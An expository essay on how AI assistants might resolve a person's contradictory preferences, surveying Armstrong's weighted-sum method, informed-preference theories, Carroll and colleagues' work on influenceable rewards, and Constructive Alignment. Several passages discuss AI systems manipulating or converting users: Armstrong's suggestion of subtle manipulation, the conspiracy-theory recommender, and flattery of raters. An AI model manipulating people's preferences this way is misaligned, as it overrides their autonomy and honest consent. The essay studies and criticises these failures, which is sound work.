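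The sixth criterion is appealing. Someone may have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but contradictory ones about food in general, and a repair shouldn't change her ranking of the fruits. But niplav proves that no method can always meet this criterion and also return a manageable number of rankings. For example, thirty options might form ten circles of three, with every option in a higher circle preferred to every option in a lower one. Picking one comparison from each circle gives a consistent part, and there are 3¹⁰ ways to pick. One ranking can respect at most two of the three comparisons in each circle, so it contains at most 2¹⁰ of these parts. Covering them all takes at least 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, rankings, and this minimum grows exponentially with the number of circles.

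Adding strengths can also break the second criterion. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 1, A to C by 1 and B to C by 10. Her ranking is A, B, C, with no circle. Least squares gives B a score of 3 and A a score of 0.67, because her strong preference for B over C outweighs her weak preference for A over B. A designer who wants to leave consistent rankings alone should therefore check for a circle before using least squares.

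### When one preference has priority

So far, Mara's distrust has been one of three comparisons. If it has priority, perhaps because she has just repeated it as an instruction, the assistant must keep it and give up something else. Haret and Wallner study this case in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021). They borrow from AGM, a theory of belief change named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in which a person accepts new information and gives up no more of her old beliefs than necessary.

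Suppose Mara's old ranking was software, handwork, extension, but she now insists that the extension is better than the software. The method starts with the new comparison and adds every old comparison that doesn't conflict with it. It then adds the remaining comparisons between neighbours in the old ranking, from most to least important, skipping any that would complete a circle. If stronger preferences count as more important, the method adds software over handwork first. Handwork over extension would then complete a circle, so the method leaves it out.

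| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the weakest comparison | Software | Handwork | Extension |
| Least squares | Software | Extension | Handwork |
| Give the distrust priority | Extension | Software | Handwork |

If the two old comparisons are equally important, the method drops both. That leaves only Mara's preference for an extension over the software, so handwork has no place in the ranking.

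Haret and Wallner set out four conditions for a reasonable revision. The result must combine the new information with comparisons from the old ranking, add nothing else, and keep whatever isn't in dispute. The other two require the choices to be consistent from one revision to the next. Haret and Wallner prove that any method meeting these conditions behaves as if it ranked the old comparisons by importance, even if nobody wrote that ranking down.

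The last two conditions apply only when later information doesn't overturn earlier choices. Suppose someone's old ranking is A, B, C, D, and C over D is her least important comparison. If she insists that D is better than A, the method keeps A over B and B over C, and drops C over D. If she then also insists that C is better than A, the method can't keep both A over B and B over C. Once it drops one of them, C over D is consistent with the rest again and can return, even though it was the least important. If an assistant revised Mara's ranking several times, a preference it had discarded could return in this way.

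Haret and Wallner claim only to show how to make choices coherently, not which choice is right. Their method also assumes that the new preference takes priority. If Mara's distrust came first and her wish to use the software came later, the method would protect that wish.

### Preferences about preferences

Mara may have her own view about which of her preferences should have priority. In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who craves a drug but also wants not to act on the craving. The addict identifies with the second desire, even when he gives in to the first. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. According to Frankfurt, someone is a person because they care which of their desires they act on.

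In 1974, Richard Jeffrey treated such cases as preferences among preferences. A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining while preferring to be someone who prefers to abstain. These preferences are consistent because the first ranks things he might do and the second ranks sets of preferences he might have.

Identifying with one side of a conflict doesn't determine how much that side should count, since a meta-preference can be as weak as a vague feeling that one ought to prefer opera. To use meta-preferences, an assistant needs to know how strong they are and how they affect the preferences they are about.

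### Armstrong's weighted sum

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way to combine a person's contradictory preferences into one ranking. He and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's preferences, so he looks for them in her mental models. A partial preference, as he defines it, compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor. He admits that calling these comparisons her preferences is a normative assumption.

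People have only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the agent has to ask about others. Armstrong restricts it to "one-step" hypothetical questions, which are short and stay close to the person's ordinary state of mind, such as "Would you rather file late or use the program?" A long story about a shopkeeper ruined by a careless bookkeeper wouldn't qualify, because it could create a preference instead of revealing one the person already had.

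Each answer gets a weight according to how strongly the person holds the preference. Armstrong describes an early version of the calculation in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). The agent collects statements the person might agree with and gives each statement v a weight w(v) between 0 and 100. It also estimates an endorsement e(v, R) between −1 and 1, which measures how far the statement approves or disapproves of a reward R. His description amounts to the formula

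combined reward = Σ_R max(0, Σ_v w(v) × e(v, R)) × R.

For each reward, the agent multiplies every statement's weight by its endorsement and adds up the results. If the total is negative, the agent sets it to zero. It then multiplies each reward by its total and adds the results together.

Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. If she always eats bacon, the bacon reward is 1 and the slimness reward is 0, and if she never does, the values are reversed. Suppose "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 60, "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 50, and each fully endorses its own reward. Always eating bacon is then worth 60 and never eating it 50. If eating bacon for breakfast once a week gives her 0.7 of each reward, it is worth 42 + 35 = 77, so the agent recommends that.

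Suppose she also agrees that she isn't worried about her body weight, and this statement has a weight of 30 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness. The total for slimness falls to 20. The weekly breakfast is now worth 42 + 14 = 56, and the agent recommends bacon every day. If the statement had a weight of 70, the total for slimness would be −20 without the floor at zero, and the agent would try to make her fat. The floor prevents the agent from treating her indifference as a wish to gain weight. If she did want to gain weight, the agent would treat that as support for a different reward.

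Some preferences have no weight yet. The bacon eater may never have thought about liposuction, which would let her have both rewards. If someone tells her that "lazy people can cheat" by having it, she may turn against it, and if they say that "efficient people can optimise", she may approve. Armstrong would average the weights she might come to give the preference in futures where she thinks about it without undue influence, but he acknowledges that he hasn't yet defined those futures. Until he does, the designer could determine the weight by choosing which futures to include.

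Statements can also endorse or oppose one another, sometimes in a circle. Suppose someone thinks, with a weight of 30, that she should act on impulse more often, and with a weight of 20 that she should plan more. Each statement fully opposes the other. Armstrong resolves this by putting the statements in an order, letting each one adjust the weights of only those after it, and averaging the resulting weights over all possible orders. If impulse comes first, its weight stays at 30 and planning's falls to zero. If planning comes first, its weight stays at 20 and impulse's falls to 10. The averages are 20 for impulse and 10 for planning.

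The averaging always gives an answer, but so would other rules. If each statement reduced the other at the same time, impulse would have a weight of 10 and planning none. Armstrong accepts such arbitrary choices. He aims for an "adequate" result that avoids disaster by the person's current standards and gives her strong preferences a strong influence unless other preferences strongly oppose them.

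### Meta-preferences and a robot that sorts eggs

In a later version, meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences before the agent adds everything up. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes this as a top-down procedure in which the agent combines the highest meta-preferences first, then uses the result to adjust how it combines the next level.

Armstrong illustrates this with an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes (rubes) and blue eggs (bleggs) into bins. It prefers a rube in the right bin to a rube in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. If the right bin is worth +x and the wrong bin −x, this preference would make x 10, while another would make it 12. Fitting the two together gives 10.46. The same calculation gives 8.60 for bleggs, which the robot cares less about.

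The robot also has two weak preferences about the belt. It prefers rubes on the floor to rubes on the belt, with a weight of 2, and it cares where on the belt an object is, with a weight of 1. Together, these produce a penalty of 4.44 when a rube leaves the room and 2 when a blegg does.

Now suppose the robot has a meta-preference of weight 2 against preferences that don't involve the bins. The meta-preference acts on the weights of the underlying preferences, which are only 2 and 1, so it reduces both to zero. All the values for the belt then disappear, including the penalty of 4.44, even though it is larger than the meta-preference's weight. A second meta-preference, of weight 1, favours treating rubes and bleggs alike. It lowers the rube weight from 20 to 19 and raises the matching blegg weight from 17 to 18, which narrows the gap from 3 to 1.

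The meta-preference subtracts up to 2 from the weight of each preference it opposes, so its effect depends on how someone lists them. If the robot had ten belt preferences of weight 1, the meta-preference would remove all ten, but it would only reduce a single belt preference of weight 10 to 8. Counting Mara's reasons to file on time raises the same difficulty. Armstrong has the agent group similar preferences before combining them, so the result depends heavily on how it groups them.

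Suppose Mara has a meta-preference of weight 2 against letting her suspicion of software decide how she runs her business. It reduces her preference for an extension over the software from 2 to 0, and the remaining comparisons rank the software first. Deleting the weakest comparison gave the same ranking, but now the assistant has a reason from Mara for dropping that comparison. If she instead has a meta-preference of weight 3 for trusting her suspicions, it raises the same comparison from 2 to 5. Least squares then ranks the extension first, with a score of 0.67 against 0 for the software.

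Missing preferences cause a different problem, because they can produce values that the person has no reason to accept. The robot has no preference that compares bleggs on the belt with bleggs elsewhere, so Armstrong's method treats them as separate groups and gives each group an average value of zero. Some positions on the belt therefore receive positive values, although Armstrong says common sense would never make them positive.

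### Preferences that more results can't outweigh

Adding weights together suits preferences that a person is willing to trade against each other, but works less well for some process preferences. Armstrong uses "gratifications" for preferences about how one achieves something, such as wanting to win a game cleverly rather than merely win it. He counts them among identity preferences, which concern what sort of person one is, and suggests combining identity preferences by taking something closer to a minimum than a sum.

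In his example, two robots sort objects in the same room, and each wants to achieve at least as much as the other. If the first robot has sorted objects worth x and the second has sorted objects worth y, the first robot's utility is roughly the smaller of 2x and x + y. Suppose similarly that Mara wants to do at least half of her bookkeeping herself. If she has entered 10 invoices and the program 30, the result is worth 20, the smaller of 2 × 10 and 10 + 30. One more invoice from Mara would add 2, while ten more from the program would add nothing.

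A minimum prevents a fast enough program from outweighing her wish to take part, as one always could in an ordinary sum. But the assistant then has to identify which of her preferences work this way. If it treated a mild dislike as a minimum, she would wait weeks for accounts she would happily have handed over.

### Why Armstrong keeps almost every preference

Armstrong would rather give a preference a low weight than remove it, mainly because a theory of what people want becomes dangerous when it leaves something out. An agent that cared only about preventing pain might end all meaningful contact between people, since contact sometimes hurts. Most people also prefer not to be totally lonely, and an agent that counts that preference has a reason not to do this. A preference that seems messy or redundant may be the one that rules out a terrible plan. For the same reason, Armstrong distrusts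 elegant theories that are simple because they ignore large parts of what people want.

He also thinks preferences rarely conflict completely. A kind person with violent urges might do charity work and play aggressive online games. Maximising the weighted sum can lead to such a compromise when one exists, as it did with the weekly bacon breakfast.

But keeping a preference doesn't ensure that it has any effect. If Mara's only choices are to run the program or not, a weight of 2 against running it changes nothing when the weight in favour is 5. Her distrust influences the result only if there is an intermediate option, such as letting the program prepare the accounts while she approves each entry. An assistant that uses a weighted sum therefore has to look for such options, because the formula ranks only the options it is given.

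Armstrong makes an exception for false beliefs. If a woman wants to date someone because she expects the relationship to make her happy and respected, the agent should treat happiness and respect as her goals. If the relationship would bring neither, the agent should steer her away from it. Similarly, a preference that depends on the belief that trees can think becomes a preference about what to do if trees could think. He would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's concepts may no longer apply and their predictions of their own satisfaction are often wrong.

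The exception covers errors of fact but not bad character, so a cruel person's ranking will be cruel. Armstrong has suggested removing malicious preferences only when an agent combines several people's rankings.

Because of the exception, it again matters why Mara distrusts the program. Armstrong's method drops an objection that rests only on her false belief about errors, but keeps a process preference at its full weight. He defines the difference in terms of her mental model, which her assistant can't observe directly. He suggests using what people say as evidence when they are likely to be telling the truth, so in practice the assistant would have to ask her and decide whether to believe the answer.

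### The preference to reject the result

Many people dislike being told what they want. If the assistant announces that Mara really prefers the software, she may answer that no machine will tell her what she prefers. Armstrong discusses this reaction in the 2018 post under the heading "You're not the boss of me!". The reaction is a problem for any method meant to include all of a person's preferences, because it is a preference against the method's own output. If the assistant takes her protest into account and announces that she prefers an extension, she can reject that too.

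The method avoids some forms of self-reference by assuming that a statement can't endorse itself, and it deals with statements that oppose one another by averaging over orders. But Mara opposes whatever ranking comes out at the end, not a particular reward or preference, and the formula can't represent that.

Armstrong's first suggestion is to ignore her disagreement if it would be equally strong whatever the assistant computed. If her objection takes 10 off the score of every option, their order stays the same. But the assistant could also compute no ranking and leave the choice to her, and then she would have nothing to reject. Her objection wouldn't lower that option's score, so if the objection is strong enough, the assistant should leave the decision with her.

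He also suggests treating the reaction as a gratification, a preference about how the ranking is made. Mara may not mind using the software and object only to having the conclusion imposed on her. The agent could then draft a ranking and refine it with her, which might make her more willing to accept it. This seems sensible for people who object to being bypassed.

Armstrong's most troubling suggestion is that if the ranking is safe, we might want the agent to subtly manipulate the person until she accepts it. When a reader asked why, he said this would compensate for rebellious impulses. The reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the agent less and rebel more. The suggestion is also in tension with the rest of his method, which excludes futures in which the agent has unduly influenced the person. If the assistant changes Mara until she agrees with its ranking,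 her agreement can't show that the ranking was right.

In a related case, the agent predicts that in ten years Mara will give some preference a weight of either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and uses the average of 50. Either way, the agent will be acting on a weight that she doesn't hold. She may reasonably want the agent's ranking to match her own, but the agent could satisfy that wish by changing her until she gave the preference a weight of 50. Armstrong leaves this problem open.

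### Wei Dai's objections and later work

Before the agent combines partial preferences, it has to extend each one from the few situations the person had in mind to every possible situation. Armstrong had suggested that standard machine learning could do this. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, doubts that an agent could do it. He answers that he values positive conscious experiences but has no way to determine whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Sorting his preferences into groups wouldn't tell the agent either. He thinks people extend such concepts by doing philosophy, and that researchers would have to understand how people do this before they could teach it to a machine.

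Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning can't do this yet. He replies that the difficulty belongs to an earlier stage, in which the agent works out what the person's concepts refer to in the world. The agent still has to solve the problem there before the weighted sum means anything.

Another reader questions Armstrong's claim that an intelligent agent would avoid obvious disasters such as total loneliness. If designers build the procedure for combining preferences separately and then give the agent its result, the agent's intelligence can't correct a flaw in the procedure. Armstrong explains that he meant a narrower claim, that if the ideal procedure is right, even a rough approximation of it should avoid outcomes that people can easily recognise as terrible. He says that whether the ideal procedure is right needs more research.

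A critic in the discussion of another of Armstrong's posts, *A theory of human values*, raises an objection related to Dai's concern with philosophy. Armstrong's method uses each person's own meta-preferences to determine her final preferences, but most people haven't thought much about how to settle conflicts among their preferences. The method could lock in their present views before anyone understands how to do such thinking well. The critic would worry less if the person were a philosopher such as William MacAskill.

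Armstrong expects human preferences to become stable soon anyway, and would rather start from a ranking designed to be stable than let them drift until they stabilise. He grants that many people see moral growth as part of who they are. Some of that growth could continue under a stable ranking, because a person can keep learning facts that change how she acts on her preferences. But he has no full account of how a stable ranking could leave room for real changes in her values. Lock-in is a small risk for an assistant that serves Mara tonight, since it can compute her ranking again tomorrow, but a much larger one for an agent that acts on one ranking for decades.

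Armstrong later studied the difficulty of extending concepts. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes "model splintering", in which the concepts behind a goal break down. He compares this to physicists giving up the ether, a substance they had thought filled space. Some of their earlier results still held, but they had to find a new framework and extend the old results into it. The sorting robot faces a simple version of the same problem when purple cubes arrive on the belt. It can ignore them, treat them as rubes because of their shape, or give them a value in between, and its existing preferences don't determine which is right.

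Mara's instruction could also turn out to have more than one meaning. She may tell the assistant to keep the program away from her books, and then learn that her bank has used the same program for years to label the payments she copies into them. It's unclear from her old preference whether those labels count, and giving that preference a more precise weight wouldn't make it clearer.

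## Asking what the person would want if better informed

Mara's assistant could ask which preferences she would have if she knew more, instead of weighing the ones she has now. It would correct her false beliefs, let her reflect (or predict where reflection would lead her), and then do what her better informed self would want for her actual self, who has a return to file tonight.

Philosophers developed this procedure as a theory of what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) traces its appeal to two intuitions. What is good for someone seems tied to what does or could motivate her, but it doesn't seem tied to what motivates her when she misunderstands the facts. On these theories, her good therefore depends on what would motivate her if she understood the facts.

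### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt set out a detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and called it cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter, without anyone praising, threatening or rewarding her. Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives this treatment. For example, a man who once fell ill after eating bad fish may refuse all fish. If he pictures how rarely fish harms anyone each time he thinks of eating it, his aversion may fade, in which case Brandt counts it as irrational. If it doesn't fade, Brandt counts it as rational, however odd its origin.

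Picturing facts vividly can also destroy desires that nobody would call mistaken. Allan Gibbard points out that someone who dwelt on her fellow diners' digestion might stop wanting to eat in company. Mara could come to distrust the program more if she vividly pictured its rare errors, just as people in Dietvorst's experiments trusted a good model less after seeing it err.

A fully informed Mara would know the tax code by heart and might want to do the return herself in twenty minutes. That preference doesn't help the actual Mara, who would need until three in the morning. In his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton therefore asks instead what the informed self would want the actual self to want, given the actual self's situation. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the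 actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, even if the informed Lonnie were not thirsty himself.

### Fred, the two boxes and the diamond

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to AI. He proposed that a superintelligent machine should start from what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster, although he illustrated the idea with a single person.

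Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is for box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A helper could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from his mistake. Fred's volition for the diamond doesn't settle which of these to do. If he also has a process preference against being fooled, he will care whether the helper opens the boxes or secretly moves the diamond.

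Predicting someone's volition can go wrong in several ways, and Yudkowsky gives names to three quantities that a helper should watch.

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person now. It is short if she would readily agree, medium if she would need long education and argument, and long if she would find the result incomprehensible.
- Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can foresee or compute.
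- Muddle is contradiction within the volition. A person might not want the banana if she got it, yet complain if she didn't.

Yudkowsky would let people extrapolate their friends' wishes only over short distances, because people predict badly and are too ready to interfere for someone's own good. If a friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his decision. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to powerful machines. He sees little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him about a fatal wish and then grants it anyway.

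The more remote a future self is from the present person, the less weight its wishes should carry, and "do this" should lose more weight than "don't do that". If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying all of it.

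### What better information does for Mara

If Mara refuses the program only because she overestimates its error rate, learning the true rate would make the program worth 92 to her, and her two wishes would no longer conflict. The distance between her current wishes and her better-informed ones is short, because the program's record would convince her. If she is awake, the assistant can show her the record.

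If Mara also has a process preference of 120 against the program, she would still refuse if better informed, so the assistant knows that her refusal doesn't depend on the mistake. The earlier questions about error rates and identical books are a practical way to find out which case she is in.

The procedure may not help if Mara knows all the facts but hasn't decided how much it matters to her that a program did her books. There is then no false belief to correct. Reflection might lead her to an answer, but it might also lead to several. Suppose the assistant predicts a 60% chance that she would settle on a process preference of 50 and a 40% chance that she would settle on 120. On the earlier figures, running the program would be worth 42 or −28, and the average is

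0.6 × 42 + 0.4 × (−28) = 14.

An agent that acts on the average would run the program, despite a 40% chance that the reflective Mara would object. When spread and muddle are too high, Yudkowsky wants an early machine to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Under a similar rule, Mara's assistant would have to consult Mara.

A person's preferences can still conflict even when the assistant can predict her reactions with certainty. If Mara would resent the program's work once she saw it, and would resent the fine if the program stayed off, more information won't give the assistant an option she would be content with.

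### No single view of every life

Mara needs only a few facts to compare an evening with the program to an evening without it. But a theory of her good has to compare whole lives. She could keep the shop, become a teacher or join a religious order, and the informed Mara would have to know what each life is like.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Descriptions can't fully convey what some lives are like to a person who hasn't lived them. She could try living them one after another, but the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones. After twenty years in business, for example, she couldn't find out what life is like for someone raised in a closed religious community who has never known anything else. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would have to recover all the memories at the end, and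 she might not judge well after that.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticises the related ideal of surveying all one's possible lives. A person needs certain traits to appreciate a life from the inside, and different lives can require incompatible traits. For example, a believer experiences a life of prayer differently from someone without faith, and nobody can be both at once.

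The best reply is to give up the claim that full information defines a person's good, but keep the claim that more information usually improves her choices. Someone who has talked to ten teachers is a better judge of whether to teach than someone who has talked to none, though neither has seen every possible life. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Sobel's paper, draws a related distinction between the view that a person's idealised response makes something valuable and the view that it tracks an independent fact about value. Most philosophers who idealise hold the first view. An assistant doesn't have to take a side, because it can treat Mara's informed preference as evidence about what to do tonight. The reply is weaker for an agent that plans decades of someone's life, because such an agent has to compare the kinds of lives that Sobel and Rosati discuss.

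### The informed self as a stranger

A designer could try to meet the first objection by giving the informed Mara enough memory and imagination to take in every life, but each added power makes her less like the actual Mara. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations such theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Mara may treasure a free evening because she gets so few, and a self that remembers a thousand lives may not value it. Sobel also worries that such a self might view her ordinary life as we would view life after severe brain damage, and might want it to end. Mara could then fairly ask why that self's wishes should count for her.

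Railton can answer that the informed self has to advise the actual Mara, with her tiredness and limited memory, rather than choose a life for itself. This helps, provided the adviser still cares about her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a further limit in Railton's view. Mara's informed self can't want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so she must be able to acquire the desire rationally. The information her informed self could reliably convey to her therefore limits what it can reasonably want for her.

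The same limit would suit an assistant. If its only evidence for the program is a confidential file that Mara can't check, it should be slow to act on what she would want after reading it. Yudkowsky's short distances and Armstrong's one-step questions also keep the informed version of a person close to the actual person. But under any of these limits, the assistant can't act on an insight that Mara could reach only after years of study.

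People can also dispute the conditions for an informed preference. Franklin and colleagues point out that requirements such as calm, full information and time to think are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and a designer who requires calm reflection has already ruled out their view. Yudkowsky would let the person's volition determine how it is extrapolated, including which desires count. But he concedes that the machine needs a well-defined procedure before it can look for a better one, and its programmers have to choose that first procedure.

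### When the order of the arguments matters

Suppose Mara starts with a process preference of 80 against the program, and the assistant has two honest arguments to give her. The first, that the program is much like the calculator she already uses, halves whatever objection she has when she hears it. The second, that a shopkeeper ought to know her own books, adds 60 to her objection.

| Order | After the first argument | After the second | Value of running the program at a 2% error rate |
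|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, then own books | 40 | 100 | −8 |
| Own books, then calculator | 140 | 70 | 22 |

She hears the same arguments both times, but refuses the program in one case and accepts it in the other. Repeating the arguments, as in Brandt's therapy, doesn't help. If they keep alternating, her objection ends up swinging between 120 after the argument about her books and 60 after the one about the calculator, so the result depends on when she stops.

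The effects in this example are invented, but Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that people often resolve conflicts among their preferences inconsistently, depending on their circumstances and on how the issue is presented. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that if Fred, his imagined hunter-gatherer, studied for years until he could write the code for an AI, different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs.

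A defender of informed preferences can say that Mara hasn't finished reflecting until she has compared the arguments side by side. That comparison may well remove some of the effect of their order. An assistant can also predict her answer under several orders and act only if the predictions agree, which treats disagreement as spread. It shouldn't choose an order to get a particular answer, because that would be steering her with true statements.

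### When the agent changes the person

An assistant that talks to Mara every day will change some of her preferences whether or not it intends to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of such cases. An ordinary reward function R is fixed and scores each step from a state s to the next state s′ through an action a. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the step, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward becomes

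R_θ(s, a, s′),

and the action can change θ as well as s. Any version of the person can now evaluate any step, including steps that occur while she is in a different state, so the designer has to decide whose evaluation counts.

In the main example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If it leaves him alone, he stays in his original state or returns to it. The original Bob gives −100 to each step at which the system shows him the theories and 10 to each step at which it doesn't. The converted Bob gives 100 and −100 respectively. The totals over three steps are as follows.

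| Whose evaluation counts | Always show the theories | Always leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob's, at every step | −300 | 30 |
| The converted Bob's, at every step | 300 | −300 |
| Bob's own at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob's own at the end, applied to every step | 300 | 30 |

The original Bob and the converted Bob recommend opposite plans. If the system adds up what Bob feels at each step, it will convert him, because the original Bob objects only once and the converted Bob is pleased from then on. With only two steps, converting him would be worth 0 and leaving him alone 20, so the system has more reason to change him when it plans further ahead.

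Carroll and colleagues object that defending the conversion on the grounds that 100 is better for Bob than 30 assumes we can compare the satisfaction of different selves on one scale. Such comparisons also give each self a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could protect himself by reporting −1,000, and the converted Bob could respond with a larger number.

### Eight objectives and their failures

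Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. Two of their other examples show failures that Bob's case doesn't. In one, adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he would hate the life once he became one. In the other, a recommender can serve clickbait, which pleases users at first and then disillusions them.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
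|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each step | It converts Bob if the system plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It ignores the original Bob and converts him even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts out converted, it keeps him that way; it also pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the person she would have become without the system | It can't aim for improvements on that person, and it still pushes Derek into poetry |
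| Constrained real-time reward | The person's own at each step, but the system must leave her development unchanged | It often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's current one, for the next step only | It serves clickbait, and it makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen version of the person | Someone must choose the version, and the system can still push her away from it |
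| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | In Bob's case it permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, discards any plan that some version of the person would rank below inaction. Among the rest, it looks for one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Showing Bob the theories even once makes things worse by the original Bob's standard, so inaction is the only plan left. Derek's case shows how an objective can push someone away from the version of himself it serves, because an assistant that counts only his original ambition will turn him into a poet who dislikes every day of being one.

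These failures also affect systems already in use. Carroll and colleagues liken recommenders trained on clicks to the real-time objective, and language models trained on human ratings to the final one. The language models fit the final objective because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

They class extrapolated volition as a privileged reward because it gives authority to the version of the person who knows more and has thought longer. It therefore shares the problem of how to choose the right version. Information alone might not protect Derek either, because he could know that he would be unhappy as a poet and still want to be one.

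Changing the story can also change which plan seems right. Suppose Diana is on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates each nudge −100 while she is tired and 100 once she has energy. Her other numbers also match Bob's. Many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, and no objective based only on the numbers can do both. Carroll and colleagues grant that this happens partly because the model leaves out relevant facts. A designer could add some of them, such as whether the system deceived anyone, but including them all would be very hard.

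Mara's false belief about the error rate is easier to handle in principle. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change in the reward function, and mention evaluating every step as the person would with correct beliefs. An agent would then gain nothing by deceiving her. But the agent would have to separate her beliefs from her preferences, which it can't do from her behaviour alone.

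The model relies on small invented examples in which the designer knows every reward. These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve someone whose preferences change.

### Constructive Alignment

ParetoUD avoids unwanted influence mostly by doing very little. *Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran, treats influence as unavoidable and natural, and tries to set limits on it. It divides a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of her identity, and abstract values. For Mara, these might be going to bed, getting the return filed, being someone who keeps her own books, and honesty.

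The agent tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to constraints. One of them, inner coherence, limits conflict between the layers. At each time t, the agent measures how far the layers disagree, D(t), and adds the results over the whole period:

J = D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + …

The factor γ is at most 1 and can make later conflict count for less. A plan is admissible only if J is at or below a tolerance ε. Kanwal and Tran suggest several measures of disagreement, including the number of pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders.

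Suppose Mara ranks the program first, handwork second and an extension last when she goes by her wish for sleep, but handwork first, an extension second and the program last when she goes by her identity as a bookkeeper. The two rankings differ on two of the three pairs, so D is 2. If the conflict lasts three nights and γ is 1, J is 6, which exceeds a tolerance of 5.

The assistant could lower J by finding an arrangement that suits both layers. Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who works to support her family until the work harms the family, and who might need to revise the goal of earning more. But Mara's assistant could also talk her out of caring about her books after the first night, which would reduce J to 2. The coherence constraint alone permits this. The constraint also counts conflict that Mara had before the assistant arrived, so the assistant could exceed the limit even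 by doing nothing.

Other constraints are meant to restrict such influence. Bounded influence limits how far and how fast the agent may move her preferences from where they would have been under some baseline. Epistemic integrity forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate in expectation, so the assistant couldn't persuade her by citing a false error rate. Reflective endorsement requires that she not regret the result too much, judged by her final preferences. As with the final-reward objective, an assistant that had changed those preferences could pass this test easily, so the test depends heavily on the limit on influence. Under uncertainty, the agent should also favour plans that keep her options open.

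Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing the agent with a baseline of no intervention isn't enough when a person's preferences are already developing under addiction or discrimination. An adaptive preference, which someone forms by adjusting to a lack of better options, would be one such case.

Kanwal and Tran describe their formal model as a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open how to measure the layers, which baseline to use and how strict each limit should be. These choices matter to someone like Mara, who may want both her sleep and her own bookkeeping and see no need to become more consistent. If the model set a strict limit on inner conflict, her assistant would have to treat the conflict between those two wants as a problem to solve.

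## Excluding preferences for their content or their origin

A calm, well-informed person can still want to see a neighbour ruined, and someone who has gone without for years may sincerely want no more than she has, even when she knows the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people defend the view that satisfying a preference always adds to a person's well-being. Philosophers and economists have therefore proposed filters, which are rules for excluding certain preferences even when they are strong, informed and stable. A filter can exclude a preference because of its content (what the person wants) or its origin (how she came to want it).

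### Malice and resentment

The economist John Harsanyi proposes a filter by content in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond*, which Sen and Williams edited in 1982. He wants social decisions to satisfy people's informed preferences, but he would exclude clearly antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argues that our duty to help others get what they want rests on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of ill will. Harsanyi still counts the malicious person as a member of the moral community, but gives the hostile part of his personality no say in it.

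Harsanyi also holds that only a person's own preferences can determine what is good or bad for him. This is compatible with excluding a sadist's preferences, because the exclusion concerns what other people owe the sadist, not what is good for him.

Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic games in which players make others worse off even though it costs them something. The article distinguishes this spite from altruistic punishment, in which someone penalises a person for breaking a social norm. An observer who saw only the payments might not be able to tell the two apart.

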